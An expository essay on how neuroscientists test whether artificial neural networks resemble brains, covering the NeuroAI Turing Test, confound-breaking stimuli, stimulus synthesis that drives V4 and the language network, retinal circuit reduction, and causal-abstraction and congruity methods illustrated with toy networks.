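Brain-Score ranks networks but has no pass mark. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if people cannot distinguish its behaviour from a person's. The new test also requires that the model's internal activity differ from a brain's by no more than one brain's differs from another's. Cao and Yamins had already suggested comparing a model with an animal in the same way as two animals, and Feather and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test.

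The researcher chooses a distance measure, which could come from regression or RSA. She calculates the distance between every pair of animals, then between the model and each animal. The model passes if its distances are not systematically larger than those between animals and a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets.

The second condition matters most when there are few animals. Suppose the distances between three monkeys are 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34, and the distances from a model to the same monkeys are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54. All the model's distances are larger, but there are only 20 ways to divide six numbers into two groups of three, so a rank test gives a two-sided p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. The difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, so the larger average is the only sign that the model is unlike the monkeys.

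Feather and colleagues report that models have reached about 90% of the consistency between individuals on common datasets from macaque IT, the mouse visual cortex and human fMRI. The best models are still far below the consistency between animals in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of monkeys, and models also fall short for human hearing and language. They conclude that the older object-recognition datasets are nearly exhausted as tests and that the field needs harder ones.

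Noisy recordings or too few neurons make two animals look less alike than they are, which lowers the pass mark. Feather and colleagues regard this as a fault of the datasets, and suggest checking whether the consistency between animals keeps rising as researchers record more neurons or show more stimuli. The choice of stimuli can also cause a false pass. The network that read only the patches added to its pictures matched IT as well as an ordinary network did, so it would probably have passed whenever the ordinary one did.

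### Matching a region's relationships with other regions

*Only Brains Align with Brains* applied this test to 47 vision models, using fMRI scans of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. With regression, the best models matched a person's brain at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every visual region. Models with quite different designs and training also scored about equally well. The study therefore also required a model of one region to have the same relationships with other regions as that region has.

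The researchers compared a region in one person with every visual region in another person and called the resulting list of scores an alignment pattern. They then made the same kind of list for a model layer and correlated the two lists. In this invented example, both models match V1 equally well.

| | Score with V1 | Score with V4 | Score with a face-selective area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
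| Model 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Model 1's pattern correlates with the human pattern at 0.99, and Model 2's at −0.5. Model 2 may contain so many kinds of features that it can match any visual region. It would be useful for predicting V1, but V1 itself resembles the face-selective area less closely than Model 2 does.

The human patterns were consistent across people and distinct for each region. For six regions, including V1, V2 and V3, they also resembled the pattern of physical connections in scans of 1,065 other people more than expected by chance. No model reproduced the patterns as well as another brain did. The V-JEPA 2 video models, which had the highest overall scores, failed the new requirement in most regions. The main analysis used RSA because the regression scores left little room to improve.

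### Which parts of the response does a model recover?

Two models can also get the same score by predicting different parts of a region's activity. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect this in fMRI data. The method treats each response as a point in a space with one axis per voxel and looks for directions along which the brain's responses are reproducible. The researchers split the responses to repeated showings of each picture into two halves, predicted one half from the other, and noted which directions the prediction recovered. Averaging over many random splits gave each direction a weight, ω, for how consistently it was recovered.

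Next, they predicted the same person's responses from another person's brain or from a network. The predicted responses lie along certain directions of their own. Coverage, c, is 1 if a reliable direction lies entirely within these and 0 if it is at right angles to all of them. For the k directions with the largest weights, the overall coverage is

Σ ω_j c_j / Σ ω_j.

Suppose two reliable directions have weights 0.6 and 0.2. A network with coverage of 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second has an overall coverage of 0.70, while a network with coverage of 0.9 on both has an overall coverage of 0.90.

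Nakamura and colleagues used scans of eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs several times. On average, other people's brains covered 0.96 of the leading direction and 0.87 of the first ten. They also found 29 cases in which a trained network and an untrained network of the same design predicted a region almost equally well, with correlations within 0.01 of each other. In 23 of these cases, the two networks' coverage differed by more than 0.035, while only a tenth of equally accurate pairs of human brains differed by that much. The trained network had the higher coverage in 21 of the 23.

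This helps explain why untrained networks sometimes score so well. An untrained network may predict a region as accurately as a trained one while missing directions that can be recovered from other people's brains. But Nakamura and colleagues tested areas only up to V4 and don't know what the directions represent. They describe high coverage as evidence about one region, dataset and fitting method, and they don't take it to show that a whole network is like the brain.

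Neither alignment patterns nor coverage can identify a mechanism, because both depend only on recorded responses. A computer file containing another person's responses to the same pictures would do as well on both as that person's brain, even though a file computes nothing. Cao and Yamins's condition that a model must run excludes the file, but it would not exclude a network that reached the same responses by different steps.

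### Separating features that usually occur together

Experimenters can design stimuli that help to distinguish such networks. Many of the pictures in Brain-Score came from experiments that varied the object, its pose and its background. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, object that the benchmark pools these pictures without measuring how each change affects the predictions.

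Malhotra and Bowers used one of the benchmark's IT datasets to find out which parts of the pictures mattered. They fitted the usual regression, then tested it on 168 pairs of pictures showing the same object in the same pose on different backgrounds. The network received the same picture the monkey had seen in the control condition, and the other picture from the pair in the swap condition. In all four networks they tested, swapping the background reduced the explained variance by more than half.

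Malhotra and Bowers consider this a serious flaw because the benchmark is meant to measure how well networks model object recognition. Feather and colleagues reply that IT neurons respond to more than an object's category, and that a good model of IT should predict their responses to backgrounds too. Both can be right, since much of the score doesn't measure object recognition, but the drop doesn't show that the networks are poor models of IT. If IT responds to backgrounds, even a perfect model would do worse when given the wrong background. A useful further control would be to predict one monkey's responses from those of another monkey that had seen the swapped background. If that prediction score also fell by half, the drop would not be evidence that networks differ from monkeys.

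Shape and texture are harder to swap than backgrounds because they belong to the same object. Suppose a neuron's response is 10 to anything dog-shaped and 2 to anything cat-shaped, while an artificial unit's activity is 10 for dog fur and 2 for cat fur. On ordinary photographs of dogs and cats, the unit predicts the neuron perfectly. The experimenter then adds pictures of a dog shape with cat fur and a cat shape with dog fur. Across the four kinds of picture, the neuron's responses are 10, 2, 10 and 2, and the unit's are 10, 2, 2 and 10, so the correlation falls from 1 to 0.

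In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of this kind to show that networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture where people rely on shape. Training a network on pictures with misleading textures made it rely more on shape, so the original reliance on texture must have come partly from the training pictures and not from the network's design alone.

Some features are hard to separate in natural stimuli. For instance, longer written words usually have more sounds. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, describes how this made comparisons between language models and the auditory cortex misleading. Models trained only on text could predict activity in areas that process the sounds of speech. When her team located and disrupted the information about word length inside a model, it could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. Its predictions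 had apparently relied on the number of letters as a substitute for the number of sounds.

Removing information from the model worked here because the researchers had a good idea what to remove. Toneva writes that they noticed the problem only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. In a less familiar area, they might not have known that the prediction was suspicious.

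### Choosing stimuli to control activity

A researcher can test a model rigorously by searching for stimuli that it predicts will produce an unusual response, then showing them to the animal. She doesn't need to suspect a particular confound to do this, because the stimuli often look unlike anything used to fit the model and so break many accidental correlations at once.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used encoding models to control neural activity in area V4 of monkeys. Three macaques first saw 640 pictures of objects on natural backgrounds, according to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* The researchers used activity inside AlexNet to build a model of each recording site. They then generated images that each model predicted would make its site respond strongly, and showed these to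 the monkeys. The new images made V4 sites fire more than natural pictures did. Bashivan and colleagues also gained some independent control over groups of sites, though they said the method was not yet perfect.

This is stronger evidence than an ordinary score, because a model that relied only on accidental features of natural photographs would probably fail on images without them. A related test checks which changes to an image a neuron ignores. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used a model to find the image predicted to excite each V1 neuron most, and to design varied images that should excite it nearly as well. The controls were copies of the best image altered in random directions, and every control was closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, than any of the designed images were. The controls excited the neurons only 55% as much as the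 designed images did. The model had therefore identified particular changes that preserve a neuron's response, and pixel similarity to the best image cannot explain why they do.

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, extended this approach to language-responsive areas on the left side of the brain. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner. The team averaged the activity for each sentence across these areas and across people, then used ridge regression to predict the averages from one layer of GPT2-XL. Predictions for new sentences correlated with the recorded activity at 0.38, against an estimated noise ceiling of 0.56.

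The team next used the model to search about 1.8 million sentences for 250 predicted to drive a strong response in the network and 250 predicted to suppress its response. The first group included "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the second "We were sitting on the couch". Three new people read these sentences mixed with the original 1,000.

| Compared with ordinary sentences | Sentences mixed together (3 people) | Sentences grouped by type (4 other people) |
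|---|---|---|
| Sentences chosen to drive activity | 85.7% higher | 12.9% higher |
| Sentences chosen to suppress activity | 97.5% lower | 56.6% lower |

The responses had the same order in both experiments, but the effect sizes differed greatly. Both experiments had few participants, and a percentage can change a great deal when the baseline response is small. The conclusion that the model can choose sentences that raise or lower activity is therefore much safer than any single estimate of how large the effect is.

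The team also tried altering sentences directly instead of searching for them. In two people, sentences altered to raise activity did so by 57%, but those altered to suppress it failed. Tuckute and colleagues suggest that this was because many had turned into something like lists of words, and the model had not been fitted to predict responses to those. The failure is useful because it helps show which kinds of text the model can be trusted on.

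To find out what the chosen sentences had in common, the researchers used GPT2-XL to measure how surprising each sentence was and had people rate its grammar, plausibility and other properties. Sentences produced more activity when they were more surprising or were rated less grammatical or less plausible. Each of these correlations had a magnitude of about 0.3 for the ordinary sentences. The correlations partly describe what the areas respond to, but they don't explain how the areas detect that a sentence is strange.

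### Why control leaves the internal steps open

Control through stimuli depends only on the relationship between a system's inputs and outputs. For example, of the two toy networks that detect when exactly one input is on, one uses hidden units A and B, and the other uses C and D. Whichever network a researcher used as her model, she would turn on one input to get a high output and both or neither to get a low output. Her control would succeed every time, but she would learn nothing about which hidden units the system had.

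The language study shows a sign of the same problem. Tuckute and colleagues found that features from BERT also predicted responses in the language areas well, even though BERT processes each word using the words on both sides, while GPT2-XL uses only the words before it. Good prediction therefore didn't depend on this basic difference in how the models process a sentence.

The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* suggests that image synthesis could provide causal evidence by letting researchers control one brain area and observe the effect on another. The method establishes that the images cause the activity. But the signal from an image passes through the retina and many groups of neurons before it reaches V4, and it may affect other areas by routes that bypass V4. To show that V4 caused a change elsewhere, the experimenter would have to alter V4 itself. A researcher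 on the V4 study made a modest claim in Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*: "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful".

### From prediction to a circuit in the retina

Work on the retina shows how researchers can go from a predictive model to a proposed circuit. In 2023 Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues reported that a three-layer convolutional network predicted the responses of retinal output cells to natural scenes nearly as well as the reliability of the recordings allowed.

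They then compared the network's internal units with interneurons, the cells that carry signals between the light receptors and the output cells. The interneuron recordings came from separate experiments and were not used to fit the network. Even so, the interneurons' activity correlated strongly with that of some internal units. A network with quite different intermediate steps could also have predicted the output cells, but it would have been much less likely to match the interneurons.

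The network also reproduced responses that physiologists had discovered with artificial stimuli, although it was trained only on natural scenes. For example, if a light flashes at regular intervals and then stops, some output cells fire at about the time the next flash was due. Neither the network's accuracy nor its reproduction of this response explained how the retina produces it, so researchers had to examine the network's internal parts.

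Hidenori Tanaka and colleagues had described a way to do this in 2019. They calculated how much each internal unit contributed to the output for a particular stimulus, combined units that did the same job at different places, and discarded those that contributed little. In the first toy network, when both inputs are on, A contributes 2 to the output and B contributes −2, so an explanation of why the output is 0 has to include both. When only one input is on, B contributes nothing and can be left out.

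For several retinal responses, this reduced the network to a small circuit with a few types of unit. The circuits were consistent with earlier research, and one suggested a new explanation. Unlike the accuracy score, such a circuit implies that a response needs particular types of interneuron. Physiologists can test this by blocking those cells to see whether the response disappears or changes as the circuit predicts.

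Feather and colleagues cite this work in reply to the complaint that predictive networks are impossible to interpret. They argue that it is easier to find an explanation in a network, where researchers can measure and change every unit without noise, and then test it in the animal. But the retina is a favourable case because anatomists already knew its layers and main cell types, which gave the researchers a good idea of which parts of the network to compare with which cells. They would have far less knowledge to guide that comparison in IT.

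### Silencing a part can mislead

Blocking a cell shows whether a response depends on it, but not necessarily what the cell does. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording made this point by applying neuroscience methods to a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated an early microprocessor with 3,510 transistors while it ran three video games, then disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling certain transistors stopped *Donkey Kong* but not the other two games. These transistors carried out simple operations that *Donkey Kong* happened to need, but a neuroscientist might conclude that they were specialised for the game.

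*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it affects behaviour, and its causal role is the operation it performs. The *Donkey Kong* transistors were causally relevant to the game. To discover their role, a researcher would have to predict which signals should change when a transistor fails and which should stay the same.

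Even relevance can be difficult to establish. Hu and colleagues note that briefly silencing a brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupts the birds' song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the region. They take this to mean that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals. Artificial networks can produce the opposite error. When researchers remove one of a language model's attention heads (the parts that combine information from different words), later parts of the model sometimes compensate, so the head looks less important than it was.

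Combining several interventions can resolve some of these ambiguities. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in a part of its motor cortex become active on both sides of the brain. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Together, the results suggest that either side can maintain the plan and restore the other after a disturbance. The first result alone might have suggested that the activity didn't depend on the cortex.

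### Swapping activity to test an algorithm

Researchers can alter an artificial network more precisely than by silencing parts of it. In 2021 Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed a test based on causal abstraction, the idea that an algorithm describes a network if changing the algorithm's steps has the same effects as changing the matching parts of the network. The researcher specifies an algorithm and which part of the network holds each of its intermediate values. She runs the network on one input, replaces one part's activity with its activity for another input, and finishes the run. She then makes the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and checks whether the outputs agree.

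In the toy network, unit C is 1 when only the first input is on, unit D is 1 when only the second is on, and the output is C plus D. A researcher might propose that the network outputs 1 if either C or D is 1. This rule predicts the correct output for all four inputs.

She runs the network with only the second input on, so C is 0 and D is 1. She then sets C to 1, its value when only the first input is on. Both detectors are now on, so her algorithm gives 1, but the network gives 2. She described the detectors correctly but was wrong about the last step, where the network adds their values. No ordinary input could have shown this, because none turns on both C and D.

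Once she corrects the last step, her algorithm agrees with this network for every possible swap, but it fails on the network with A and B. If A detected when only the first input was on, it would be 0 when only the second was on, and copying that value into a run with both inputs off should leave the output at 0. Instead, A becomes 1 and so does the output. Exchanging the proposed roles of A and B doesn't help. The swap therefore distinguishes two networks that give the same answers on all these inputs.

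The researcher must choose carefully which part to swap. If she replaced the whole hidden layer, the network would always give its answer to the second input, whatever algorithm it used.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A BERT-based network that did the task well matched parts of a logical algorithm they had written, while a simpler network did not. The match is much more specific evidence than a high score, because the algorithm had to predict the effects of changes the researchers made inside the network.

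Passing the test still doesn't prove that the network uses the proposed algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that agreement is necessary but not sufficient, and they cite research showing that several algorithms can fit one circuit. In the toy network, B adds the two inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. When the inputs can only be 0 or 1, multiplying them or taking the smaller one gives the same value as B. Swapping values between these inputs can't distinguish the three descriptions, but setting both inputs to 0.5 can, because B is then 0, the product is 0.25 and the smaller value is 0.5.

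### Do two networks share an algorithm?

Sun and Toneva try to avoid part of this difficulty by asking only whether two networks use the same algorithm, without identifying that algorithm. Their method uses representational similarity again, but with a better standard of comparison. Networks that compute in the same way can still have different representations, so Sun and Toneva measure how much representations vary among networks that share an algorithm.

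They start by finding the first network's circuit for a task. Changing parts outside the circuit should leave the algorithm intact, so each change produces a variant that implements the same algorithm. They then record whether the first network is closer to one of its own variants or to the second network, and do the same starting from the second network. They measure closeness by how well a linear transformation can convert each network's representation into the other's.

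If the two networks share an algorithm, a network's own variant should be closer only about half the time. The score, which they call congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|,

where n is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and s is the number of comparisons in which the network's own variant was closer. If the variant is closer in 100 of 200 comparisons, s/n is 1 and the score is 1. If it is closer in 190, s/n is 1.9 and the score is only 0.1.

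The approach resembles the NeuroAI Turing Test, with variants of a network in place of other animals. Here, though, the researchers know, or at least have good reason to believe, that the variants share a mechanism.

To check the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list first and two looked for duplicates. For each algorithm, they created 100 networks with different designs and weights, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks that implemented the same algorithm. Between networks that implemented different algorithms, it averaged 0.43 when both sorted the list and 0.01 when one sorted and the other looked for duplicates, so the score also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

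They then tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 models of two sizes shared one circuit for this task, while the Pythia family used another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such results hold up, a researcher could study a circuit in a small model and use congruity to check whether her explanation likely applies to a much larger one.

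Two pairings between the families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why. The method also assumes that changing the unimportant parts of a network gives a fair sample of the ways to implement its algorithm. If two networks implemented the same algorithm in ways that such changes never produce, they could wrongly appear to use different algorithms. The researcher doesn't have to describe the algorithm, but she does have to find the circuit to know which parts are safe to change. Nobody has a complete enough circuit for a brain area such as IT.
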